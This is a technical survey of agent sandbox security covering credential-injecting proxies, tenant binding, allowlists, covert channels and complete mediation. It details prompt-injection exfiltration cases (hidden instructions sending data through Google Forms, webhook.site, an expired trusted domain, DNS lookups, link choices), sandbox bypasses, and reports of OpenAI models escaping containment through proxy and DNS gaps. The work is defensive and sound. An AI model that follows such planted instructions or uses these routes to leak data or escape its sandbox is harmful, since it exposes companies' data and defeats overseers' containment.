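By default, the proxy replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body of a request. The company can restrict replacement to the headers, which Anthropic recommends where possible because programs often build the body from material the agent is working with.

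OpenAI offers similar vaults for agents in its hosted sandboxes. One list sets which domains the sandbox can contact, and a separate list sets which hosts can receive a particular secret. A company could therefore let the agent read a website without letting the proxy send that site a key.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also shows how to limit the harm when a key has to stay in the sandbox. In the setup it describes, the program that carries out the agent's commands needs a key, and the agent's code can read it. That key can only connect environments to OpenAI's service, so a thief can't use it to call other API functions.

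#### Systems that write the header

Other systems don't need a placeholder. In Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a customer writes a rule for a domain, and the firewall adds the authentication header to matching requests. It replaces any existing header with the same name, which Vercel says prevents code in the sandbox from substituting its own credentials.

Vercel's firewall decrypts traffic only for domains that have such rules. It also creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops. This avoids the shared signing keys that made some older interception products dangerous.

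Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy on the user's own computer, which overwrites the authentication header on encrypted requests. Docker also has an experimental feature that uses placeholders for other secrets. There, the proxy also checks the service's responses, because an error message might repeat the request's headers and reveal the secret. It can recognize the secret in several common encodings, but Docker warns that it can't catch every form.

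Cloudflare (2026) lets customers write a small program that runs outside the sandbox and attaches credentials to requests to chosen domains. NVIDIA's OpenShell software injects credentials into an agent's calls to language models.

#### Where injection doesn't work

Some services never receive the secret itself. Amazon's cloud, for example, requires the program to sign each request with its secret, so a program that has only a placeholder would produce the wrong signature. For such cases, OpenAI advises keeping the credential in the company's own application and letting the agent request the operation through a tool.

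A second problem arises when a program exchanges a stored secret for a temporary token. Anthropic's proxy changes only outgoing requests, so the sandbox would receive the new token in readable form. Anthropic tells customers to make the exchange elsewhere and store the token in the vault.

### The rule in full

Both designs need a check on the function as well as the account. The complete rule looks like this:

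```
for each request from the sandbox:
    if its domain is not on the allowlist: reject
    if its function is not on the list for that domain: reject

    with session-token matching:
        if it carries no credential: reject
        if it carries any credential except the session's token: reject

    with credential injection:
        delete every credential it carries
        add the company's key for that domain

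    forward the request
```

A proxy that injects credentials has to delete every credential already in the request. A service may accept a key in more than one place, so if the proxy replaces only one header, the service might use a key left elsewhere in the request.

The table shows what would happen to four requests to the storage service, assuming the tenant restriction checks every request, not only sign-ins.

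| Request | Allowlist alone | Tenant restriction | Session-token matching | Credential injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload with the session's own credential | Reaches the company's account | Reaches the company's account | Reaches the company's account | Reaches the company's account, using the key the proxy adds |
| Upload with an attacker's key | **Reaches the attacker's account** | Service refuses it | Proxy rejects it | Reaches the company's account, because the proxy replaces the key |
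| Upload with no credential | Depends on whether the service accepts anonymous uploads | Depends on whether the service accepts anonymous uploads | Proxy rejects it | Reaches the company's account |
| Session's own credential, but a function not on the list | Service accepts it | Service accepts it | Proxy rejects it | Proxy rejects it |

When a request carries an attacker's key, session-token matching produces an error, which the company can record and investigate. Credential injection instead sends the spreadsheet to the company's own account, so nothing leaks, but the agent receives a normal success message and the company may never find out about the attack. A proxy could combine the two by rejecting requests that carry someone else's key and adding the company's key to the rest.

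Injection also lets every program in the sandbox, including malicious ones, act with the company's authority. These programs can use the key for as long as they can reach the proxy, even though they can't copy it. So the company should choose a key with few permissions. If the sales agent only needs to upload spreadsheets, its key shouldn't allow it to share or delete them.

The function check is easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, a rule can apply to particular paths, but a request that matches no rule still reaches the approved domain unchanged. If the company adds its key only to uploads to the sales folder, an upload to another folder would go through without the company's key and with any key the agent had added. Vercel tells customers to end the list of rules with one that rejects everything else.

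### Hiding the key doesn't choose the account

Product descriptions tend to emphasize that the agent never sees the key. Hiding the key protects the company's account from theft, but it doesn't stop an attack like the one on Cowork, where the attacker supplied a different key. The table therefore compares each system's documented handling of keys from other accounts.

| System | Where the real credential is | What happens to a key from another account |
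|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork after the repair | Session token inside the virtual machine | Proxy rejects it |
| Vercel's firewall | Outside the sandbox | Firewall replaces it if the request matches a rule and the key is in the header that the rule sets |
| Docker, built-in services | Outside the sandbox | Proxy replaces it on encrypted requests but leaves it on unencrypted ones |
| Docker, custom secrets | Outside the sandbox | Not documented |
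| Cloudflare's outbound programs | Outside the sandbox | Depends on the code the customer writes |
| Claude Managed Agents vaults | Outside the sandbox | Not documented |
| OpenAI vaults | Outside the sandbox | Not documented |

Placeholders give the least assurance that a request uses the right account. The proxy looks for a placeholder and replaces it, but a request with an attacker's key contains no placeholder. Unless the proxy makes another check, it will forward the request and the data will reach the attacker's account. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proxies may make such a check, since they have to read the requests anyway, but their vault guides don't mention one. A company can test whether the proxy blocks these requests by sending a harmless file from inside the sandbox with a key from an outside test account.

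Removing foreign keys should be technically simple. Docker's proxy already strips authentication headers in one situation, when an add-on asks for a credential that the user hasn't approved.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, a September 2026 paper, shows how a system can pass a test of one property without having the other. The paper tested an agent platform that keeps credentials in a vault. From inside the sandbox, the researchers contacted three websites that send back a copy of whatever they receive, and none of the copies contained the platform's credential. A request to OpenAI's API failed because it had no credential, even while the agent had a working connection to GitHub, so the platform had not sent its GitHub key to the wrong service.

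However, all three websites answered, so the sandbox could reach them. A hijacked agent could presumably have sent them a spreadsheet instead of a test message. The test is good evidence that the key didn't leak, but it doesn't show that other data would be protected.

The researchers also scored several threats by likelihood and impact, before and after adding the vault. The score for sending a credential to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, which left it as the highest remaining risk. These scores are judgments, not measured rates, but the difference makes sense because a vault doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do with a key.

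*AI Identity* points out that OAuth can confirm that a token is valid and has the right permissions, but it can't prevent an attacker from persuading the agent to use those permissions on the wrong target. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

### Reference architectures from 2026

Several papers combine these controls into complete designs for running agents. Most of the designs keep credentials away from the agent, but they differ in how closely they check its requests and in how much of each has been tested.

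#### A healthcare company's agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the security of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent would have a small companion program called a sidecar that holds its credentials. To use Claude, for instance, the agent would send its request to the sidecar, which would add the key and forward the request. A separate network policy would limit each agent to a short list of domains.

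The abstract describes this as a working system with results from 90 days of use, but the paper later calls the sidecar and the individual allowlists the "current migration target". The newest machines in use still kept credentials in files and filtered only domain name lookups.

The company audited its existing machines and found 12 API keys in one agent's startup file, where any program on the machine could read them. It fixed this and three other serious problems the same day. These results are a good reason to take keys away from agents, but they don't show how well the sidecar works. The paper claims that its design addresses nine of eleven known attack patterns, but this claim comes from comparing the design with published cases, not from repeating the attacks.

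The design may also leave the gap that Cowork had. The same network policy lets both the agent and its sidecar reach Anthropic and GitHub, and Maiti doesn't describe a rule that forces the agent to use the sidecar. Without one, a hijacked agent could contact those services directly with an attacker's key.

#### Agents that manage servers

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes a stricter design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent can't contact most services. It sends a structured request to a gateway, which checks the request and passes it to a separate tool server that holds the credentials.

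The gateway reads the details of each request as well as the tool's name. For example, it can let an agent propose code changes only in approved repositories. This goes further than checking the credential because it also limits where an agent can send data using the company's own key.

The gateway also checks which user the agent is acting for. It exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool server allows only actions that both are permitted to take. So an employee can't use an agent with broader permissions to get around the limits on their own account.

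Requests to the language model are an exception in the example configuration, where a domain allowlist lets the agent contact the model provider directly. The gateway can handle this traffic too, but if it doesn't, the company needs another way to check which account the agent uses with the provider.

Narasimha has only described this design. The paper includes sample policies and a theoretical analysis of four attacks, but no measurements of how many attacks the design stops or how much it slows the agent down.

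#### Designs built around identity

*aiAuthZ* (2026) also puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a separate system that the agent can't alter. Its main concern is proving which user the agent is working for:

1. The user signs each message to the agent with a personal key.
2. The gateway checks the signature and confirms that the message is recent and that nobody has sent it before.
3. It records that user as the active user of the session.
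4. When the agent wants to use a tool, it sends the gateway the session's identifier and a reference to the user's latest verified message.
5. The gateway looks up the user, applies the company's rules, and allows or refuses the action before anything happens.

The gateway uses the signed message to determine whose permissions apply, so the agent can't choose them. But the signed message proves only who started the task. If the sales agent then reads a file with hidden instructions, its next request is still tied to a verified user, so the company's rules also have to specify where the agent may send requests.

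*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) addresses agents that work across several organizations. It gives each agent its own certificate, so the agent has a separate identity, as a user or a device does. Its developers have released an open-source proxy that companies can put in front of existing agents without changing the model. A certificate could help a service tell one company's agent from another's, but the service would still have to compare the agent's identity with the owner of the account receiving the data.

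## Which leaks remain when tenant binding works as designed?

Tenant binding keeps an agent out of an attacker's account, but data can also leak through the company's own account. The sales agent could upload the spreadsheet to the company's storage and then create a public link to it. It could also email the figures to an outsider or enter them in an online form that anyone can fill in. All of these requests can use the right account, so a proxy that sees every request and checks every account correctly could still let them through.

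### What binding removes

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the proxy to permit a request whose contents or effects the attacker can observe. Tenant binding blocks requests that act on unapproved accounts, but data can still leak through any other permitted request that an attacker can observe in either way.

Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted material and can send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft. After one reported attack, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, advised users to connect the agent only to sources with trusted content. Willison thinks that is hard to do because attackers have so many ways to get an agent to read their text, and he generally finds it easier to remove the agent's ways of sending data out.

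Researchers have published demonstrations of several leaks that didn't depend on an attacker's account at the approved service. Most of the products involved had no tenant binding. The demonstrations show which routes exist but not how often criminals use them.

### Sharing from the company's own account

A file's contents can leak even if the file stays in the approved tenant. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work. The agent could email the user without asking for approval, and those emails could include images from outside websites. When the user opened the message, their computer fetched the images, and the request could carry data to whoever ran the website.

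OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login. A hijacked agent could leak one of these links through an image, and the attacker could then download the file.

An account check on the agent would have passed, because the mailbox and the files both belonged to the user. The approval rule failed because it treated the user's own inbox as a safe destination. OneDrive would also have allowed the download, since the link itself granted access.

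Vercel warns that data can be exfiltrated through an allowed domain unless the company also restricts the permissions or sessions attached to that domain. The key suggested earlier for the sales agent, which can upload but not share, would stop the agent from creating links. A company can also ban public links throughout its tenant if the storage service has such a setting. The company should test whether the ban covers download links that programs request, because a service may handle those separately from the links people create with a "share" button.

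### Messages that outsiders can read

An email from the company's account to an attacker also passes an account check, because the check covers only the sending account.

Support systems have the same problem, though less obviously. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by Cato Networks against Atlassian, whose software many companies use to track support tickets. An outsider submitted a ticket with hidden instructions, an employee used an AI tool on it, and the tool followed the instructions with the employee's privileges. People who file tickets can usually read the replies, so an agent that answers tickets is writing to outsiders even if it contacts only the company's own support system.

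One control is to check the recipient as well as the account. Narasimha's gateway does this for code changes, and a proxy could do the same for email by letting the sales agent write only to company addresses. The customer-run proxy that Tuttle describes could also remove sensitive fields from a message before forwarding it.

Human approval is another option, and it is more practical for messages than for everything an agent does. Most agents would write to a new outside address far less often than they run a command, so users would see fewer requests and might read them more carefully. The Copilot Cowork case shows that a company that waives approval for "internal" messages also needs to know what happens when someone opens them.

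Content scanning can add a second layer here, mainly against data that the agent hasn't disguised.

### Services that accept data from anyone

Researchers have demonstrated the Google Forms leak that PromptArmor warned about. In January 2026 Willison reported on a flaw in Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, hidden instructions in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Those emails included financial, legal and medical information.

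Superhuman restricted where its pages could load images from, but the permitted sites included docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms. A form can save data that arrives in the web address of an ordinary page request, so loading an "image" from that address was enough to submit an answer. Blocking the types of request that normally send data wouldn't have helped. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

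Binding can only partly close this route. Session-token matching would stop an anonymous submission, but the sales agent could submit the same form while signed in to the company's account, and the answers would still go to the form's owner. Credential injection could add the company's credential to the submission. As with an attacker's storage bucket on AWS, the proxy has to check who owns the destination as well as whose credential the request uses.

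In November 2025, PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, by hiding instructions in a web page that looked like a technical guide. The agent collected code and cloud credentials, then used its browser tool to send them to webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see whatever arrives there. The browser tool had a domain allowlist, but webhook.site was on it by default. Antigravity also blocked its agent from opening the credentials file, but the model read it through the command line. At the time, Google listed data exfiltration through prompt injection as a known issue it was working to fix.

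#### Why read-only access isn't enough

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured how easily an agent leaks data through a tool that only fetches web pages. They gave the agent a company knowledge base containing a secret about a fictional project, then asked it to summarize a blog post. The post contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret and include it in the address of another page request. The attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server.

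They tried many versions of the hidden text, such as translations, encodings and rewordings:

| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.2% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 6.0% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |

Larger models weren't consistently more resistant. The larger Qwen3 model leaked more often than the smaller one, but the larger Hermes 4 model leaked less often. The rates are for 2025 models with no other defenses, and the researchers tried each version only once per model, so an attacker who made repeated attempts might succeed more often.

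An allowlist would have stopped this attack, because the data went to a server that no company would approve. But the experiment shows that an agent can send data out while only reading. Read-only access reduces the risk on an approved service if it removes the ability to publish or share, but not if the service stores or displays what people put in web addresses.

#### Limiting the agent to particular functions

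The safest response is to block the domain. A coding agent with access to credentials has little need for a site like webhook.site. If the agent needs part of a service, a proxy that checks which function each request uses can limit the agent to that part. For example, each online form has its own path, so a company could allow its own form and block all others on the same domain.

Willison also suggests limiting the damage from a leak by making sure that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts that don't run live systems and have strict spending limits.

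### Sites with no tenant to check

Some websites serve the same pages to everyone and have no customer accounts. The site's owner can see every request, so a company that approves the domain is trusting its owner. The company also has to notice if the owner changes.

Salesforce missed such a change in its Agentforce product, as Willison recounted in September 2025. Noma Security entered hidden instructions through a form that companies use to collect details of potential customers. When an employee asked the AI about that entry, its reply included an image whose web address contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired. Noma registered it and received the data.

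Tenant binding had no account to check, because the image request didn't need a login. Salesforce corrected its list of domains and added a "Trusted URLs" feature that stops the agent from creating links to untrusted sites. A company with its own allowlist could avoid the same mistake by regularly checking that each domain still belongs to the organization it approved.

Other services, such as the package registry npm, have accounts but may not support a tenant restriction header. If the company's proxy also can't recognize the company's credentials for such a service, it can allow downloads and block publishing.

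It can also limit when the agent has access. Tuttle suggests installing software during a trusted setup stage and removing access to the registry before any AI-generated code runs. The same policy could briefly allow access to a destination at the end so the agent can send its results. Time limits work well for software libraries, which the agent usually needs only at the start. They offer less protection for the sales agent's upload, because a hijacked agent could wait until the storage service became available.

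### Approved services that contact someone else

A proxy can check the agent's request to an approved service, but not a request that the service then makes to a third party. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Cowork dealt with one case by blocking headers that would make its server fetch something from another address.

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found a leak of this kind in Vercel Sandbox. In October 2026, AIR showed that code in the sandbox could make an approved server contact an attacker's server, which let data out even though the sandbox itself had connected only to the approved server. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to work out a patch, and it appears not to have announced one by early December. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

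Two months before AIR's report, Tuttle wrote for Vercel that one way data can escape a sandbox is through a trusted package service that becomes a relay.

Services also exchange data with each other by design. Claude's connectors let it read from services such as Google Drive and Slack. If an employee connects a company account on one of these services to a personal Claude account, company data can move between the two providers without passing through the company's proxy. PromptArmor's *How to Prevent Use of Claude Personal Accounts in Your Org* describes a setting that blocks such connections, but only for Google Drive, Google Calendar, Gmail, Microsoft 365, Slack and Smartsheet. Employees can still link company data to a personal account through many other connectors.

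A company can look for these routes by checking which functions of an approved service fetch an address, send a notification or connect another application. If the agent doesn't need those functions, the proxy can block them. This won't catch behavior that the provider hasn't documented or doesn't know about, as in the Vercel case. The company may then have to wait for the provider to fix it.

### Information in the choice of requests

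An agent can also leak information through its choice of permitted requests. Claude's chat version can remember details from a user's past conversations, and it has a tool for reading web pages. To stop Claude from putting private data in a web address, Anthropic limited the tool to addresses the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned.

But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used this. On his website, Paul presented a series of links and persuaded Claude to choose among them based on what it knew about the user. Claude didn't make up any addresses, so the tool allowed every request. But Paul could see which links Claude had opened, and those choices spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following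 links in fetched pages.

Such choices carry little information. By Borders and Prakash's counting method, choosing one of 26 links conveys at most log<sub>2</sub>(26) ≈ 4.7 bits, so spelling out a ten-letter name, one choice per letter, conveys at most 47 bits, or about six bytes. A proxy that looked for large transfers wouldn't detect this leak.

A company's allowlist would not have included Paul's website. An attacker could read a pattern of requests to approved domains only by observing those requests or something that depends on them. This route is therefore harder to use than a public link or an anonymous form, but it is also harder to rule out.

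### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data and be sure the program won't pass the data to its author. A company faces much the same problem when its agent may be following an attacker's instructions.

Lampson listed ways the program could leak data. It might write the data to a file its author can read, or send the author a message. If the author gets a copy of the bill for using the program, the program could encode data in the amount charged. It might also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program running at the same time could measure the changes and recover the data. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel because nobody designed it to carry information.

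One solution is total isolation, where the program can't communicate with any other program. If it has to call others, Lampson's rule requires each of them to be trustworthy or confined too. A proxy that checks only the agent's own requests doesn't meet this rule, because the services the agent contacts can make requests of their own.

To close a covert channel, the company has to make everything the attacker can observe independent of the data. For example, the agent could make the same requests in the same order and at the same times, whatever it had read. But an agent is useful because it chooses its next step based on what it has found, and the more its requests depend on the data, the more they can reveal. Fixed timing also slows work, and dummy requests cost money.

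Lampson therefore suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might limit how much a channel can carry instead of closing it. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests during a task and each time chooses one of eight pages. Its choices can convey at most:

200 × log<sub>2</sub>(8) = 600 bits, or 75 bytes

This is far too little to leak a spreadsheet but more than enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. If the company allows only 20 requests and two pages, the limit falls to 20 bits per task. Leaking the same key would then take at least 13 tasks, assuming the attacker could collect a piece from each.

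The US Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* similarly treated covert channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also says that reducing their speed can slow the system for legitimate users. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes, which is another reason to keep keys out of the sandbox.

### An allowlist of ten domains

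Suppose the sales agent's allowlist has ten domains, and the company has set up tenant binding correctly wherever it can. In the table, we assume the service providers themselves are trustworthy.

| Domain | What the agent does there | Can the company bind the account? | Which outsiders could read what the agent sends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting system | Reads revenue figures | Yes | None |
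| Data warehouse | Looks up past sales | Yes | None |
| Model provider | Sends prompts | Yes | None |
| Cloud storage | Uploads the spreadsheet | Yes | Anyone with a public link |
| Email service | Sends a summary to managers | Yes | Any outside recipient |
| Support desk | Reads and answers complaints | Yes | The customer who filed the ticket |
| Code host | Fetches reporting scripts | Yes | Anyone, if a project is public |
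| Company's own package store | Installs libraries | Not needed, since the company is the only tenant | None |
| Exchange rate site | Looks up rates | No, it has no accounts | The site's owner |
| Online form service | Reads the results of a staff survey | No, it accepts anonymous answers | The owner of any form |

Without binding, an attacker could receive data through eight of the ten domains: the form service and the seven services whose accounts the company can bind. Binding stops leaks through the accounting system, the data warehouse and the model provider, where an attacker would need an account to read anything. Data can still leak through the storage service, email, support desk and code host until the company also restricts sharing, recipients and publishing.

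If the company does all of that, only the form service is still open to any attacker, but the agent can send the whole spreadsheet through it. Binding on the accounting system controls which company's figures the agent can read, but not what it does with them afterwards. Once the figures are in the sandbox, the agent can send them to any domain on the list, and an attacker who writes the hidden instructions can choose the weakest one.

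Each extra domain therefore adds risk, even if most are well protected. If each domain independently had a 95% chance (an invented figure) of having no open route, a list of ten would have about a 60% chance of having none (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). The chance would fall to about 16% for the 36 hosts that a single software-installation setting opens in Claude Managed Agents.

The company could remove the form service from the allowlist or allow only the page with its own survey results. If the agent needs wider access to the service, the company could let it read the survey first, then remove the service from the allowlist before giving the agent any sales figures. Vercel's firewall supports changing the allowlist while a sandbox is running. The agent might still pick up hidden instructions from a survey answer, but it could no longer reach the form once it had the figures.

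## What happens when traffic misses the proxy or the proxy is flawed?

Tenant binding protects the sales agent's spreadsheet only if every request passes through the proxy and the proxy reads it correctly. Claude Code has had failures of both kinds. It could once leak data through domain name lookups, which a web proxy doesn't check. Later, its network filter could approve one host while the computer connected to another. A company can deal with the first problem by making the proxy the sandbox's only route to the network. The second needs another barrier that still works if the proxy fails.

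James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force in 1972, offers a standard for judging such a check. It describes a reference monitor, the part of a computer system that controls whether a program may use a file or other resource. The monitor must check every request, programs must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test thoroughly. The first requirement, called complete mediation, is often the hardest to meet for an agent.

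### Traffic that never reaches the proxy

Programs usually find a web proxy through their settings. Pluto Security found the address of Anthropic's proxy repeated in ten settings inside a Claude Managed Agents sandbox, because different programs look for it in different places. But a program can ignore these settings, and a coding agent can write a program that does.

#### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a website, it usually looks up the server's IP address through the Domain Name System (DNS). This lookup is separate from the web request, so it doesn't pass through a web proxy. It can also carry data, because DNS servers forward the query to the server responsible for that domain, and whoever runs that server can read the name being looked up. If the name contained a short secret, an attacker running that server would receive it even if the agent never connected to the attacker's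 website.

Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in 2025 (CVE-2025-55284). It normally asked the user before running a command, but ran a list of supposedly harmless commands without asking. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* reports that some of these commands performed DNS lookups. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent leak an API key from the developer's computer through these lookups, without approval. Claude refused the researcher's first attempts but not the later ones.

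Anthropic received the report on May 26, 2025, rated the flaw as high severity (7.1 out of 10), and reported a fix on June 6. The check that failed was a rule about commands, not a proxy, but a web proxy would also have missed the leak because the data left in a DNS lookup rather than a web request.

#### Other protocols and exceptions

A proxy that handles only web traffic can't check traffic that uses another protocol. SSH is one example, so GitHub advises companies that rely on its tenant restriction to consider blocking SSH. Another is QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic that many older proxies don't handle. Blocking QUIC usually causes little trouble, because most programs that prefer it fall back to an ordinary TLS connection.

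Some applications accept only their own certificates, so they reject the one the proxy makes, even on a device that trusts the proxy's root certificate. The connection fails, so nothing leaks, but the application doesn't work. The company must then block the application or exempt its domain from decryption. On an exempt domain, the proxy can check only the domain name, not the account.

Companies also exempt banking and health sites to protect their employees' privacy. An agent does no personal banking, so its list of exceptions can be much shorter. A company that reuses its existing proxy for agents should write a new list instead of copying the employees' list.

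#### Tools that run outside the sandbox

An agent can also act through software that runs somewhere else. Anthropic moved two parts of Claude Cowork out of its virtual machine for practical reasons. One was the agent loop, which passes messages between the model and its tools. When the loop ran inside, Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user fix it. Anthropic considers the move's effect on security minimal because the code that Claude ran stayed inside, where the network controls still applied.

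The other part was local tool servers, programs that a user installs to connect the agent to something else, such as a database. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some couldn't run inside it because they had to communicate with other programs on the computer. Anthropic decided to treat these servers like any other software users install, and let administrators decide which ones to allow.

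A tool server on the user's computer makes its own network connections, which don't pass through a proxy inside the virtual machine. If the sales agent has a local email tool, for example, a hijacked agent could use it to send the spreadsheet without the message passing through the virtual machine's proxy. Anthropic routes the agent's tool calls through proxies that apply network and file rules. These proxies can block a call, but they can't control the connections a tool makes once they have allowed the call.

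Claude Managed Agents has a similar boundary. Customers can define custom tools, which run in their own applications. Pluto Security points out that the sandbox's network controls don't cover these tools, so the application has to check the agent's requests. Pluto recommends validating each input, limiting what the tool may do, and logging every call.

Tools hosted by another company are harder to control than local ones. A customer can read a local tool's code and stay on one version, but a hosted tool can change at any time after the customer has approved it. Anthropic reviews the tools in its own directory and recommends testing others on fake data first. A hosted tool's own connections start on the provider's servers, so they don't pass through the customer's proxy.

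### Closing the other routes

A company can't list every program that might ignore the proxy, but it can make sure that such a program gets nowhere. The arrangement has four parts:

1. The network outside the sandbox drops all traffic that isn't going to the proxy, whatever protocol it uses.
2. The sandbox can't look up domain names. The proxy does this on the agent's behalf.
3. The proxy checks a name against the allowlist before looking it up, because the lookup alone could carry data out.
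4. If the proxy settings tell programs to contact certain addresses directly, a network filter blocks any of those addresses that the agent doesn't need.

In April 2026 Pluto Security tested much of this arrangement from inside a Claude Managed Agents sandbox that could reach only listed hosts:

| What Pluto tried | Result | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting an unlisted host through the proxy | The proxy returned an error | The allowlist |
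| Ignoring the proxy settings | The program couldn't find the server's address | No name lookup in the sandbox |
| Connecting directly to a public IP address | No reply | A firewall outside the sandbox |
| Pointing the proxy settings at another server | The program couldn't find that server's address | No name lookup in the sandbox |
| Contacting a cloud address on the proxy's exception list | No reply | A filter on the network gateway |

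In the last and most informative test, Pluto tried to connect to a metadata service, which machines in a cloud data center can usually query at a fixed internal address for information about themselves, which can include credentials. The sandbox's settings made this service an exception to the proxy, so programs following those settings would contact it directly. Pluto's connection attempt left the container, but the gateway dropped it, as it did traffic to other private addresses. The exception was harmless only because this separate control covered the same address.

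These results apply to one product in a public beta. Pluto found that the product allowed unrestricted internet access by default, so customers got the protection only if they turned on restricted networking. Even then, the tests show that traffic had to pass through the proxy, but not whether the proxy made the right decision about each request.

### Keeping the proxy out of the agent's reach

Anderson's requirement that the proxy be protected from tampering is easiest to meet when the proxy runs on a different machine from the agent. Cowork's repaired proxy lacked this separation because it shared a virtual machine with the agent's code. In Claude Managed Agents, the proxy runs outside the container. The agent can read the token that lists its permitted hosts, but it can't change the list because Anthropic signs the token.

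A check is also weak if another program can grant exceptions to it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click could get this process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no outside process had the authority to exempt it.

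Startup order also matters. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer opened someone else's project. Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, and those settings could contain a command that ran immediately. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before reading or running anything from the project's settings.

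An agent's proxy should likewise be running, with its rules loaded, before the sandbox opens any file from outside. The rules should also be stored where the agent can't change them. If a project's settings file can add a domain to the allowlist, anyone who can edit the project can choose where its data may go.

### When the filter misreads a request

A filter can make the wrong decision even if it receives every request and is safe from tampering. Claude Code's network filter did this because two components interpreted the same hostname differently. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*, the filter checked whether the name ended in an allowed domain, but the operating system's address lookup treated the name as ending earlier. A name constructed to end in an allowed domain could therefore pass the filter and lead to an attacker's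 server.

The researcher Aonan Guan reported that the flaw affected versions 2.0.24 to 2.1.89 and that version 2.1.90 fixed it. Anthropic said its own staff had found and fixed it before receiving Guan's report. Anthropic had published no separate security notice by the time the flaw became public. VPNCentral argues that silent fixes leave companies without a clear signal to replace credentials or search their logs for leaks.

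Developers can avoid this kind of mistake by interpreting the name once and using the result for both the check and the connection. The filter should also reject any name that doesn't follow the standard format. Anthropic gives a similar rule for files. Cowork has to follow a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to a file somewhere else, before it checks whether the agent may open the file. If it checked first, a link inside a permitted folder could give the agent access to a file outside it.

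The separate sandbox software that Anthropic publishes had an earlier flaw. Before version 0.0.16, it didn't properly enforce its network restrictions if the customer had configured no allowed domains. A customer might reasonably expect an empty allowlist to block everything. A proxy should always refuse a request when a rule is missing or unreadable, and this is simple to test before each release.

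Anthropic draws a general lesson from its own failures, which is that the weakest part of a system is usually the part its developers built themselves. Across its products, three standard components had been dependable:

- the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines
- seccomp, a Linux feature that limits what a program can ask of the operating system
- gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the operating system

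The custom proxy in Cowork was the part that failed. Only Anthropic had reviewed it, whereas many companies rely on the standard components and skilled attackers have tested them for years. But a standard product with the same allowlist would have let the same file through, so the lack of outside testing doesn't fully explain the failure.

Anderson's demand for a small check is particularly hard to meet with an intercepting proxy. A filter that reads domain names has one main task, which Claude Code's filter still got wrong. An intercepting proxy also has to create certificates, manage two encrypted connections and interpret web requests. Commercial interception products have often handled certificates badly. A company can keep the proxy simpler by supporting only the services and functions the agent needs and refusing any request the proxy can't fully interpret.

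### OpenAI's move to offline training

Two incidents at OpenAI show why a company should plan for its proxy to fail. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package proxy, their only permitted route. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that another model got out in September through a gap in the filtering of name lookups.

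The package proxy was third-party software, so using an established product isn't enough to avoid the problem Anthropic had with custom code. The September incident and the Claude Code flaw 16 months earlier both involved name lookups.

#### Layers that fail separately

OpenAI had strengthened its controls between the two incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) sets out the design goal that no single compromised program or supporting service should be enough to open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced programs' permanent privileges.

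The new rules require stronger isolation for software that a model could compromise through its output. This includes an agent's proxy, because it reads requests that the agent wrote. The proxy also needs its own internet connection, which an attacker who took over the proxy would normally gain. A second firewall beyond the proxy could restrict the proxy's connections to the network addresses of approved services. This would block a compromised proxy from most of the internet, although the firewall couldn't distinguish between accounts on an approved service.

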